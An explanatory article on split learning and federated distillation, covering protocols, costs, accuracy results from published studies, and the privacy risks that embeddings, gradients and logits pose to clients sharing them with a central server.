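# Split learning and federated distillation, and what embeddings and logits reveal to the central server

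## Training a model together without pooling the data

Split learning and federated distillation let several hospitals, companies or devices train machine-learning models together while each keeps its data local. In both methods, the data holders (clients) exchange messages with a central server that coordinates the work. In split learning, a client runs the first few layers of a neural network on its private examples and sends the server the intermediate numbers those layers produce. In federated distillation, a client trains its own model and sends only that model's predictions, usually on public examples. Both are alternatives to federated averaging, the most common form of joint training, in which clients send the model itself.

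Raw records stay with the clients in all of these schemes, which regulators see as an advantage. *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives this as the reason federated learning reduces privacy risk. But clients compute their messages from the records, and the messages can still contain a good deal of information about them. *Hybrid Federated and Split Learning for Privacy Preserving Clinical Prediction* (2026) states that distributed training "is not inherently private".

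### Three hospitals and a skin-cancer classifier

In *Explainable, federated deep learning model predicts disease progression risk*, Pisula, Helbig and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict from a microscope slide whether a patient's squamous cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, would come back or spread. They started with 214 usable slides from 157 patients at one hospital, in Cologne. The model reached an AUROC of 0.92 on Cologne slides it had not seen and 0.90 on slides from Bonn, but only 0.46 on slides from Munich. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient whose cancer progressed above one whose cancer did not; guessing gives 0.5.) The Munich patients were not very different, apart from the grading of their tumours, but their slides looked different, probably because the laboratories prepare tissue differently.

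The obvious solution is to train on slides from all three cities, but pooling them would mean moving patient data. The team instead used federated averaging for 50 rounds. The AUROC across all three hospitals was 0.82. Munich's score rose by 63 per cent, while the other two hospitals' scores fell by at most 2 per cent.

Moradi, Abrahamsen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sandbox*, compared federated training with pooling the data, which they could do because their prostate scans were public. They gave one site in Norway 800 patients and one in the Netherlands 350, and scored each model by averaging its AUROC with a measure of how well it located tumours. On their in-house test set, the single-site models scored 0.69 and 0.64, while the federated and pooled models both scored 0.72. On scans from a third hospital, in Groningen, the single-site models scored 0.51 and 0.50, the federated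 model 0.52 and the pooled model 0.56, so federation achieved little of the improvement that pooling did. The confidence intervals overlap throughout. One run also failed when a client lost its connection. *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists* describes a much larger federation, a 2022 project in which 71 institutions improved a brain-tumour outlining model by about a quarter.

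### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by learned numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the results on, often after replacing any negative result with zero. For example, a toy network might read two measurements from a slide, say 2 and 1, and choose between "progresses" and "does not progress".

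Its first layer computes the sum and the difference of the measurements, which gives (3, 1). This list is an embedding, the output of an intermediate layer for one example. The second layer turns the embedding into one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The logit for "progresses" is the first number minus the second, which is 2, and the logit for "does not progress" is the second number, which is 1. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each and dividing by the total. This gives 7.39 and 2.72 out of 10.11, or 73 and 27 per cent. The run from input to output is called the forward pass.

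Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For classifiers, it is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. The loss is 0.31 if this patient's cancer did progress and 1.31 if it did not.

The gradient gives how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. At each logit, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 0.73 − 1 = −0.27 for "progresses" and 0.27 − 0 = 0.27 for the other class. The gradient for a weight in the last layer is this error multiplied by the number the weight acts on, so the weight that joins the embedding's 3 to the "progresses" score has a gradient of −0.27 × 3 = −0.81. Training moves each weight a small step against its gradient. A step of 0.1 times the gradient takes this weight from 1 to 1.08, and that change alone raises the probability of the right answer from 73 to 78 per cent.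 Backpropagation, the standard procedure, carries the error back through the earlier layers in the same way.

The toy example already shows the privacy problem. Anyone who knows that the first layer computes a sum and a difference can recover the measurements from the embedding (3, 1), since (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1. If the measurements had been 1 and 2, the difference would have been −1, the layer would have replaced it with zero, and the embedding (3, 0) would not have been enough to recover them. How much an embedding reveals depends on the layers that produced it and on what the attacker knows about them.

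### Federated averaging, the baseline

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed federated averaging at Google with phones in mind. One round goes like this:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current weights.
2. Each chosen client trains the network on its own data, typically for several passes.
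3. Each client sends its new weights back.
4. The server averages them, counting each client in proportion to its number of examples, and the next round begins.

The new weights are w = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k, where client k holds n_k of the n examples and returns weights w_k. If a hospital with 300 slides returns 0.8 for some weight and a hospital with 100 slides returns 0.4, the new value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7.

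Averaging the weights of different networks does not work in general. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers on 600 examples each and found that their average was bad if they had started from different random weights, but had a clearly lower loss than either network alone if they had started from the same weights. Sending every client the same weights at the start of each round meets this condition. Because clients do a lot of training between messages, the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than exchanging a gradient at every step.

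According to the paper, an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and usually contains much less, but some trust in the server is still necessary. The client's own numbers are multiplied into the gradient, as the 3 was into the −0.81 above, so a server can sometimes work backwards from an update to the data. This attack is called gradient inversion.

### Why some parties wanted something else

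Federated averaging makes every client train the entire network, which is demanding for a phone or a small clinic. In *Split learning for health*, Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018) compared the computation each client performed on an image-classification task with 100 clients. It was 29.4 teraflops under federated averaging and 0.155 under split learning, about 190 times less, because the server handled most of the layers.

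Another complaint about federated averaging is traffic, because each client uploads one value per weight every round. McMahan and colleagues assumed phones that upload at 1 megabyte per second or less. At that speed, a model with a billion weights, at four bytes each, would take more than an hour to upload each round. Split learning does not always reduce traffic. In a second test by Vepakomma and colleagues, it used 6 gigabytes per client against 3 for federated averaging with 100 clients, and 1.2 against 2.4 with 500. Its traffic grows with the number of examples a client holds, so spreading one dataset over five times as many clients cuts each client's traffic to a fifth.

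Averaging also requires all clients to use the same model design, and it gives every party a full copy of the model. Li and Wang (2019), in *FedMD*, considered hospitals that build models to their own specifications and vendors whose customer-service chatbots differ from client to client. Such parties may be unable to adopt a common design and unwilling to disclose their own. Exchanging predictions removes both difficulties, since any two classifiers with the same list of classes can compare scores.

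Split learning also keeps part of the model secret, because the server never sees the client's layers. Researchers disagree about whether this protects the data. *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models* (2023) reported that, in tests on five health datasets, split learning had similar accuracy to federated learning and a lower risk that someone could recover the inputs. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, dismissed the secrecy of the client's layers as "security through obscurity" and built attacks that work without any knowledge of them.

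There are other options. *A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) also covers schemes in which clients share synthetic examples, and *Unlocking distributed intelligence* (Naseh, Bozorgchenani and Shinde, 2026) surveys hybrids of federated and split learning.

### Distillation: learning from another model's predictions

Federated distillation borrows an older technique for transferring what a large model has learned to a small one that takes less computation to run. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained the small model to match the large model's probabilities for every class, including the wrong ones. The probabilities for wrong classes are informative because some mistakes are more likely than others. For example, a model is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it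 is far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot.

These ratios are between tiny probabilities, so they barely affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide all the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. Logits of 6, 2 and 0 give 98.0, 1.8 and 0.2 per cent when T is 1, and 63, 23 and 14 per cent when T is 4. The small model uses the raised temperature during training and a temperature of 1 afterwards.

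The gradient on the small model's logit for class i is (q_i − p_i) / T, where q_i is the small model's probability and p_i the large model's. When T is large compared with the logits, e^(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T. If the logits also average zero for each example, the gradient becomes approximately (z_i − v_i) / (N·T²), where z_i and v_i are the small and large models' logits and N is the number of classes. Up to a constant factor, this is the gradient of the squared difference between the logits. Under these conditions, matching softened probabilities is nearly equivalent to matching raw logits. Li and Wang have their clients align logits directly, with no softmax.

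On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained the ordinary way, made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened predictions. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they corrected its built-in bias against 3s, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's predictions on other digits. This is very good for joint training and slightly worrying for privacy, although the small network learned about a whole class and not about any individual image.

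### Two ways the data can be divided

Cologne, Bonn and Munich hold the same kind of record about different people, so their data is split by examples. *Federated Machine Learning* (2019) calls this arrangement horizontal. In a vertical arrangement, the data is split by features, and the parties hold different facts about the same people. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Li, Thapa and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that has customers' credit histories and a retailer that has the same customers' shopping histories. A medical example in *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) pairs a hospital's MRI scans with a biobank's genomic data on the same patients.

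How the data is divided largely determines which protocol the parties can use. When a hospital has the scans and a biobank has the genomes, neither can run a complete model, so there are no matching sets of weights to average. Split learning can still be used. Vepakomma and colleagues describe a radiology centre and a pathology laboratory that each run their own first layers, and a server that joins the two embeddings and finishes the computation. The parties must first establish which records belong to the same person. Li and Wang's version of federated distillation suits data split by example, because each client must be able to classify a public example alone.

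### Who might attack, and what they might want

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but studies whatever it receives. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) adopts this assumption and notes that most deployed systems rely on it. A malicious server alters the model, the loss or the messages to extract more information. The paper excludes malicious servers, partly because clients can detect the tampering by inspecting the model or the gradients. Detection is harder in split learning, where a client never sees the server's layers and can inspect only the gradients it gets back.

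Clients can also attack each other. A curious client follows the rules but examines everything the server sends back, which can be a lot, as *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out. A malicious client sends false or crafted messages. A single client can do both, and *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) allows for this, as well as for curious clients who share what they know with a curious server.

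Their aims differ too, and a protection against one may do nothing about another. In the skin-cancer example they would look like this:

| What the attacker wants | What success would mean |
|---|---|
| Inputs (a reconstruction attack) | A recognisable copy of a patient's slide |
| Labels | Whether a particular patient's cancer progressed |
| Membership (membership inference) | Whether a particular person's slide was in the training set, which amounts to a cancer diagnosis |
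| Label proportions | That 43 per cent of Munich's tumours progressed, against 29 per cent of Cologne's |
| A copy of the model (model stealing) | A classifier that behaves like the one a hospital keeps private |
| A corrupted model (poisoning, or a backdoor) | A classifier that errs often, or one that rates any slide with a certain ink mark as low-risk |

Who can pursue which aim depends on the protocol. *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020), which covers schemes that share gradients or weights, lists poisoning as something clients do. For split learning, Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, found published backdoor attacks by servers as well. In the basic form of split learning, the client sends its labels to the server, so the server doesn't need an attack to get them. Labels become a target only in variants where the client keeps them.

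An attack's success also depends on what data the attacker already has. Many attacks need auxiliary data, meaning examples that resemble the private ones. The main attack by Pasquini and colleagues requires data of the same general kind as the clients', such as other face images if the clients train on faces, but doesn't require any of the clients' own data. An outsider might struggle to collect skin-cancer slides, but another hospital running the server would already have them.

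## Running split learning step by step

*Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (Gupta and Raskar, 2018) introduced split learning as a way for data owners to train a network with the help of a supercomputer. Below, f stands for the client's layers and g for the server's. The client's last layer is called the cut layer.

ResNet-20, an image classifier with 20 layers, is a convenient example. Most of its layers are grouped into nine blocks, and researchers often train it on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. In *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023) cut it at several depths and numbered each cut by how many blocks the client runs. At split level 7, the client holds 15 layers with 124,912 parameters (the weights and a few other learned numbers), and the server holds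 5 layers with 149,130.

### One training step

For each batch of examples, the two parties do the following:

1. The client runs its layers on its private data x, which gives the embedding z = f(x).
2. The client sends z and the label y to the server.
3. The server runs its layers on z to get the logits g(z), and compares them with y to get the loss L.
4. The server works backwards through its layers. This gives it the gradients for its own weights, which it uses to update g, and the gradient of the loss with respect to z.
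5. The server sends the gradient with respect to z to the client.
6. The client carries that gradient back through its own layers and updates f.

The last step works because of the chain rule. If θ is the client's weights, then

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂z) · (∂z/∂θ)

The server can compute the first factor without seeing x or θ, and the client can compute the second without seeing g.

In the toy skin-cancer classifier, the cut comes after the first layer. The client turns the measurements 2 and 1 into the embedding (3, 1) and sends it with the label "progresses". The server finds an error of −0.27 at the "progresses" logit and 0.27 at the other. The first number in the embedding feeds only the "progresses" logit, so its gradient is −0.27. The second number lowers that logit and raises the other, so its gradient is 0.27 + 0.27 = 0.54. The server returns (−0.27, 0.54) to the client, which multiplies these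 gradients by its inputs to get the gradients for its weights. For example, the weight connecting the measurement 2 to the first number in the embedding has a gradient of −0.27 × 2 = −0.54.

Running f and then g performs the same computation as running the whole network on one machine, and the backward pass is also the same. Gupta and Raskar concluded that split training gives identical results, and their tests supported this. A network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 92.43 per cent accuracy when split and 92.45 per cent on a single machine. When trained on only a tenth of the data, the share one of ten clients would have alone, it reached 72.53 per cent.

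Split learning involves a lot of waiting because the client cannot update f until the server replies to each batch. With 64 images in a batch, one pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 782 exchanges. *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) lists this delay among the method's drawbacks.

### What each party receives

| Message | Sender | Who can read it | Where it occurs |
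|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of each example | Client | Server | Every variant |
| Label of each example | Client | Server | Basic form, and SplitFed unless clients keep the last layers |
| Gradient with respect to the embedding | Server | Client | Every variant |
| Output of the server's layers | Server | Client | U-shaped |
| Gradient with respect to that output | Client | Server | U-shaped |
| Weights of the front layers | Client | The next client | Clients taking turns |
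| Weights of the front layers | Client | A second server, which sends all clients the average | SplitFed |

The parties must also agree on a network design before they start, and published accounts differ on who chooses it. Gupta and Raskar let the server choose the design and send the client a description of its layers. In Pasquini and colleagues' version, the clients choose and the server never learns the design of f.

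After training ends, a hospital still needs the server's layers to make a prediction for a new patient, so it has to send the server an embedding of that patient's data too.

### Keeping the labels with the client

In basic split learning, the three hospitals would have to tell the server which patients' cancers had progressed. Gupta and Raskar avoided this by moving the network's last layers to the client. Vepakomma and colleagues called this arrangement U-shaped and recommended it for labels such as disease status.

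The network now has three parts. The client sends z = f(x), the server returns g(z), and the client runs the last layers and computes the loss. The client then sends the gradient with respect to g(z), and the server updates g and returns the gradient with respect to z. Each step takes two round trips instead of one, which adds delay but does not reduce accuracy, because the mathematics of training is unchanged. The client's extra computation is negligible, since ResNet-20's output layer has 650 of the network's 274,042 parameters.

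The server no longer receives the labels, but it receives a gradient that depends on them. This matters most in a version that Pasquini and colleagues describe, in which the client computes the loss but runs none of the last layers. The gradient at the logits is then negative for the correct class and positive for every other class, as with −0.27 and 0.27 above, so the server can identify the label from the signs. A client that wants to hide its labels should run at least the output layer itself.

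### Clients that take turns

Gupta and Raskar had multiple clients train one at a time. Before its turn, each client copies the front layers from the client that trained last, either directly or by downloading an encrypted copy from a server. It then trains with the server as before.

This exposes the front layers to every client in the circle. If there are only two clients, each can compare the weights it passed on with the weights it gets back, and the difference comes entirely from the other's data. A client that colludes with the server can give it f. The server could then run f on its own images and train a decoder, a network that turns embeddings back into inputs.

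Gupta and Raskar acknowledged that a server with the client's weights could build a decoder, but argued that it could not discover those weights by itself. A fully connected layer with N outputs has N! equivalent orderings. For 4,096 outputs, testing one ordering per second would take longer than the age of the universe. However, this only rules out searching for the exact weights. Zhu and colleagues instead had the server train a substitute that behaves like f.

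The order of the clients affects accuracy. Gupta and Raskar's proof covers many clients, but it assumes the data arrives in the same order as on one machine, where training normally shuffles everything together. If each client works through all its data before passing on f, the network sees every Cologne slide, then every Bonn slide, then every Munich slide. Dachille, Huang and Liu (2024), in *The Impact of Cut Layer Selection in Split Federated Learning*, warn that the model can forget what it learned from earlier clients. Shorter turns mix the data better, but the clients must pass on the front layers more often.

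### SplitFed: clients that work in parallel

Taking turns also leaves all but one client idle. Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues (2020), in *SplitFed*, combined split learning with federated averaging so that all clients can work at once:

1. Every client starts with the same front layers and sends its embeddings and labels to the main server.
2. The main server runs its layers on each client's embeddings and returns the gradients.
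3. Each client updates its own copy of the front layers and sends the copy to a second server.
4. The second server averages the copies, as in federated averaging, and sends the result to everyone.

There are two versions, which differ in what the main server does. In version 1, it trains a separate copy of g for each client and averages the copies at the end of the round. In version 2, it keeps a single g and updates it on one client's embeddings at a time, in random order. *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (2023) points out that version 1 has the same update rule as parallel federated averaging, so theoretical results for either one also hold for the other.

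Clients no longer receive each other's individual front layers, only the average. But the second server receives all of them, and the main server receives all the embeddings. Thapa and colleagues therefore assume that the two servers do not collude. If one machine runs both servers, it has everything it needs to train a decoder. If a second server is unavailable, Thapa and colleagues suggest homomorphic encryption, which would let the main server average the front layers without being able to read them.

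Their cost model shows where the time savings come from. One pass over the data takes

- T + 2pq/R + 2Kβ|W|/R when clients take turns
- T + 2pq/(KR) + 2β|W|/R + A under version 1 of SplitFed

where T is the computing time, p the number of examples, q the size of an embedding, R the speed of each connection, K the number of clients, |W| the size of the network, β the client's share of it and A the time for averaging. With ten clients sending at once, the embeddings take a tenth of the time, and so do the front layers. In tests with several clients, both versions were four to six times faster than taking turns.

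The accuracy results were mixed. With five clients and a set of skin-lesion photographs, ResNet-18 reached 79.3 per cent on pooled data, 77.5 with federated averaging, and between 79.0 and 79.2 with split learning and both versions of SplitFed. On CIFAR-10, a small network reached 69.4 per cent with federated averaging but only 62.6 to 63.8 with the three split methods. VGG16, a larger network, reached about 67 per cent on CIFAR-10 with federated averaging but learned nothing with any of the split methods. This is surprising, because Gupta and Raskar had reached 92.43 per cent on the same dataset with a network of the same family. Thapa and colleagues suggest that poorly tuned settings may be one cause. The mathematical equivalence does not guarantee that a particular network will train well.

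### Parties with different facts about the same people

When a bank and a retailer hold different features of the same customers, each runs its own front layers, f₁ and f₂. The server concatenates the two embeddings into z = (f₁(x₁), f₂(x₂)) and runs g on it. It then returns to each party only the gradient for that party's embedding. The parties do not pass on or average their front layers, because these take different inputs. The server still needs the labels, unless one party keeps the last layers.

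Before training, the parties have to line up their records, and this step can reveal which customers they share. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning* (Stubbings and Gawron) describes a way to match names without disclosing them. Each party computes scrambled codes that stay similar when the spelling differs slightly, and the parties compare only the codes.

Stubbings and Gawron, engineers at the data company LiveRamp, also built a prototype that predicted loan defaults from ten features. As they divided the features among more parties, accuracy fell and training took longer. They attribute the lower accuracy to missing connections in the first layers. If one party knows a customer's income and another knows the customer's debts, no layer before the cut can compare the two.

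Making a prediction also requires every party to be online. *Vertical Semi-Federated Learning for Efficient Online Advertising* (2022) considers the resulting delay tolerable in training but nearly unworkable in live advertising, where a system must answer each request within 10 to 100 milliseconds.

### Choosing the cut layer and the width

Zhu and colleagues stopped at split level 7 because one more block would give the client more parameters than the server, which defeats the purpose of handing the heavy computation to the server. But parameter count is a poor measure of computation, because early layers have few weights but apply each one at every position in a large image. The last column below, calculated from the layer sizes, shows the client's share of the multiplications.

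| Split level | Client's parameters | Server's parameters | Client's share of multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29,424 | 244,618 | 45% |
| 5 | 48,112 | 225,930 | 56% |
| 6 | 66,800 | 207,242 | 68% |
| 7 | 124,912 | 149,130 | 77% |

With the cut at level 7, the client has less than half the parameters but does about three quarters of the computation. An operator whose clients are phones or small clinics would need a much earlier cut to get savings like those Vepakomma and colleagues reported.

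An early cut can also improve accuracy. Dachille and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and four possible cuts. Version 2 of SplitFed scored 92.3 per cent with the earliest cut and 86.1 with the latest. Version 1 scored about 86 per cent wherever they cut, and federated averaging scored 85.3. An early cut helps version 2 because it has a single copy of the server's layers, which learns from every client's embeddings almost as if the data were pooled, and an early cut puts more of the network in that copy. Version 1 averages the layers on both sides of the cut, so moving the cut makes little difference.

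The pattern was less regular when clients held very different mixes of classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, version 2 scored 52.4 per cent with the earliest cut and 42.4 per cent with the third. On CIFAR-10, the latest cut scored slightly higher than the earliest, but the earliest cut's results varied too much between runs for the difference to be reliable.

The comparison with federated averaging is less reliable, because Dachille and colleagues trained the two methods with different optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes) and different step sizes. On one uneven dataset, version 1 scored about 13 per cent and federated averaging 28, although in theory the two should behave alike.

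An early cut is therefore better for both computation and accuracy. The main argument for a late cut is privacy, since deeper embeddings are harder to turn back into images.

Width, the number of filters (pattern detectors) in each layer, involves a similar trade-off. Doubling the width gives most layers twice as many inputs and outputs, so computation roughly quadruples. A wider network can learn more complicated patterns, but its embeddings are larger. At level 7, ResNet-20 already turns the 3,072 numbers in an image into an embedding of 4,096 numbers, and doubling the width would make it 8,192. Zhu and colleagues found that wider networks were easier to attack.

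### Use outside the laboratory

Medical researchers took up split learning early. In *Split Learning for collaborative deep learning in healthcare*, Poirot, Vepakomma and colleagues (2019) tested it on 9,000 retinal photographs and 156,535 chest X-rays, divided among up to 50 simulated participants.

The best-documented trial with real institutions is a US government pilot. Wong (2022) announced it for ONC, the federal health IT office, in *An Innovative Program to Expand the Use of HIE Data*. The pilot involves health information exchanges (HIEs), regional organisations that pass patient records between care providers. ONC's *Using Machine Learning Techniques to Enable Health Information Exchange* reports that these exchanges together receive data from more than 60 per cent of US hospitals, but that researchers rarely get to use it.

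*Breaking Barriers, Not Privacy* (Elineni, Muir and colleagues, 2025) reported that three exchanges were training a model together by June 2025. The slides for that talk, by Muir, Carlson and colleagues, describe a model that predicts five conditions from diagnoses, laboratory results and clinical notes. It had a precision of 0.8 (four in five of its positive predictions were right) and a recall of 0.74 (it found about three quarters of the true cases). The slides include no score for a model trained at one exchange alone, so it is hard to tell how much the collaboration helped.

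Much of the work went into data cleaning and communication software rather than neural networks. The contracts barred the central team from seeing any patient data, so analysts at the exchanges had to find and correct errors in how each site had coded its records. The team also replaced its peer-to-peer communication software with a client-server design and was still working on a SplitFed version.

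Companies can try the method with SecretFlow, a free, open-source toolkit. Its tutorial *Split Learning* trains a model on bank-marketing records whose features are split between two parties. A second tutorial, on recommendation models, warns readers not to use its demonstration code in production because of security concerns.

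## Running federated distillation step by step

Split learning requires all clients to fit one network design, and the server receives an embedding of every private example. Federated distillation avoids both. Suppose Cologne, Bonn and Munich have each built their own slide classifier, and all three can download a public dataset of skin slides from elsewhere. They can run their models on these slides and learn from each other's predictions.

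### One round with a public dataset

Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, describe the procedure that the main designs have in common:

1. Each client trains its model on its private data.
2. The server chooses some public examples, and each client runs its model on them.
3. Each client sends the server its logits for those examples.
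4. The server combines the clients' logits for each example into a consensus.
5. The server sends the consensus to every client.
6. Each client trains on the same public examples, with the consensus as the target.

Clients exchange data with the server once per round, so they don't have to wait for it after every batch as they do in split learning. The upload size depends on the number of public examples and classes but not on the model. For 5,000 images and ten classes, at four bytes per score, the upload is 200 kilobytes.

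The last step needs a loss that measures how far a client is from the consensus. One choice is the mean absolute error,

L = (1/C) Σ |Z_i − z_i|

where Z_i is the consensus logit for class i, z_i is the client's and C is the number of classes. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares probabilities:

L = Σ P_i ln(P_i / p_i)

Here P_i and p_i are the consensus and client probabilities. Both losses are zero when the client matches the consensus exactly.

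Say the three hospitals run their models on one public slide, and the classes are "progresses" and "does not progress":

| | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Cologne | (2, 1) | 73%, 27% |
| Bonn | (3, 0) | 95%, 5% |
| Munich | (1, 2) | 27%, 73% |
| Average of the logits | (2, 1) | 73%, 27% |
| Average of the probabilities | | 65%, 35% |

If the server averages the logits, Cologne's already match the consensus, so its loss is zero. Bonn and Munich both have an absolute error of 1, but their KL divergences are 0.27 and 0.46, so a KL loss pushes harder on Munich's model, which predicted the other class. The consensus may still be wrong, and Munich's model may be more accurate on this kind of slide than the other two. Training on private data again in the next round lets it recover some of the accuracy it lost.

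### How the main designs differ

Li and Wang's FedMD uses labeled public examples. Before the first round, each client trains its model fully on the public dataset and then on its own data. In each round, the server picks 5,000 public examples at random and averages the clients' raw logits for them with equal weights. If some clients have much weaker models, equal weighting lowers everyone's accuracy, so in one experiment Li and Wang slightly reduced the weights of two of the ten clients.

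Each of the ten clients had a different network. In the hardest test, a client might see only wolves during training and then have to recognise lions as large carnivores, which it could learn only from the other clients. Across all the tests, collaboration raised accuracy by an average of 20 per cent, usually to within a few per cent of what the same models achieved with pooled data.

Labelled public data can be hard to find, especially in medicine. Itahara, Nishio and colleagues (2020), in *Distillation-Based Semi-Supervised Federated Learning*, designed DS-FL to work without the labels. Clients send probabilities, and the server's consensus serves as the label for each public example. (Itahara and colleagues call these probabilities "logits", so anyone auditing a scheme should check which of the two the clients really send.)

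When clients hold different classes, their predictions conflict and the average can be too vague to learn from. DS-FL sharpens the average by applying softmax again with a temperature of 0.1, which changes the 65 and 35 per cent in the example above to 95 and 5. It lowers the temperature to suppress small probabilities, whereas Hinton and colleagues raised it to bring them out. At a temperature of 0.5, the result is 64.6 and 35.4 per cent, slightly flatter than the plain average, because softmax is acting on probabilities, which differ by at most 1. In tests by Itahara and colleagues, training with a temperature of 0.5 was slower than with plain averaging, while training with 0.1 or 0.01 was faster. Sharpening also makes the average look certain when the majority is wrong.

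*Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) also has clients send probabilities on unlabelled public data, but it replaces the average with a robust mean to limit the influence of dishonest clients. For each public example, the server finds the direction in which the clients' predictions vary most and removes the predictions farthest from the mean in that direction. It does this twice and averages what remains. This can also exclude predictions from an honest client with unusual data. If the server removed one hospital's prediction in the example, it would remove Munich's, and the consensus would become 84 and 16 per cent.

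In all three designs the server only does bookkeeping, although DS-FL's server can also train a model on the consensus. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *FedGEMS*, gave the server a larger model than any client could run. It needs labelled public data and handles each example in one of three ways:

- If the server's model is right, it trains on the label and stores its own logits.
- If the model is wrong but was right in an earlier round, it trains on the label and the stored logits.
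- If the model has never been right, it trains on the label and the clients' logits. The server ignores clients that chose the wrong class and gives more weight to confident ones.

The clients then learn from the server's logits. This use of the labels makes sense because a plain average gives equal weight to a client's right and wrong answers.

### Average predictions for each class

The earliest of these schemes has no public dataset. Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Communication-Efficient On-Device Machine Learning*, had each client average its model's output probabilities over its private examples of each class. With ten classes, a client sends ten averages of ten numbers each. The server averages these across clients, leaving out the recipient's own contribution, and each client adds the result to its usual loss:

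L = H(y, p) + γ · H(F_y, p)

Here p is the client's prediction for a private example, y is that example's label, and F_y is the other clients' average prediction for that class. H is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, and γ sets the weight of the second term. For a handwritten 7, F_y might also give some probability to 1.

Each message therefore contains only 100 numbers in each direction, compared with 1,199,648 for the weights of the same network. But the scheme was less accurate than federated averaging, scoring 75.2 per cent against 90.6 when ten clients each had very few examples of three of the ten digits. Jeong and colleagues raised its accuracy to 86.4 per cent by training an image generator to produce more examples of the scarce digits, but this required clients to upload a few private images, which defeats much of the purpose of keeping data on their devices.

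Itahara and colleagues found that the scheme fails almost completely when clients hold only about two classes each. A model trained on so few classes is nearly certain about every example, so its average prediction for a class is almost the same as the label. The other clients learn nothing from it because they already have that label. On handwritten digits, the scheme scored 19.6 per cent, compared with 19.4 per cent for a client training alone. DS-FL scored 98.5 per cent using 40,000 public images, and federated averaging scored 98.7 per cent.

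Clients also compute the averages directly from their private examples. In Itahara and colleagues' version, a client with no examples of a class sends zeros for it, so the server learns which classes that client lacks.

### Distillation that still uploads weights

A scheme can be called distillation even if clients send the server their full models. *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning* (Lin, Kong and colleagues, 2020) introduced FedDF, in which each client uploads its full model, as in federated averaging. The server averages the weights to get a starting point, runs all the clients' models on unlabelled data and trains the averaged model to match their mean logits. Distillation improves how the server merges the models but doesn't make the uploads any safer. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have memorised private data.

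In one comparison with 20 clients, FedDF reached 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in about 20 rounds, while federated averaging needed about 104. FedDF used unlabelled images from CIFAR-100, a dataset with different classes, for distillation, and it can also use synthetic images. Lin and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage over FedMD and Cronus, whose public datasets need careful selection and perhaps some knowledge of the clients' data.

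| Design | Public data | What each client uploads | How the server combines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedMD | Labelled; clients train on it first | Logits for each public example | Plain average |
| DS-FL | Unlabelled | Probabilities for each public example | Average, then sharpening |
| Cronus | Unlabelled | Probabilities for each public example | Robust mean |
| FedGEMS | Labelled | Logits for public examples | Confidence-weighted average of correct clients, used to train a larger model |
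| Per-class scheme | None | Average probabilities for each class of private example | Average of the other clients |
| FedDF | Unlabelled or synthetic, on the server | Full model weights | Weight average, then distillation |

### What clients gain

Shi and colleagues compared three of the designs on CIFAR-10. They divided 40,000 training images among ten clients and set aside 10,000 as public data, of which clients used 5,000 per round. The parameter α controls how evenly the classes are spread among clients, with smaller values giving more uneven mixes. The table shows test accuracy in per cent:

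| Mix of classes | Local training | FedMD | DS-FL | Cronus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even (α = 10) | 54.59 | 76.61 | 71.31 | 70.81 |
| Uneven (α = 1) | 46.06 | 75.38 | 68.45 | 67.90 |
| Very uneven (α = 0.1) | 22.75 | 60.55 | 45.01 | 42.24 |

All three designs improve greatly on local training. Clients with uneven data gain the most because they have the most to learn from others, but their final accuracy is still much lower than with even data.

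Part of FedMD's lead probably comes from training on labelled public images rather than from collaboration. Its clients first train on 10,000 of these images, while each client has only about 4,000 private images. DS-FL and Cronus do not use the public labels, so their gain of 16 to 17 points with nearly even data is a better estimate of what the clients learn from each other.

The public images in this test also came from the same dataset as the private ones, which is unrealistic. When Shi and colleagues used CIFAR-100 images instead, FedMD's accuracy fell to 72.34 per cent with nearly even data and 49.89 per cent with very uneven data. DS-FL's accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases.

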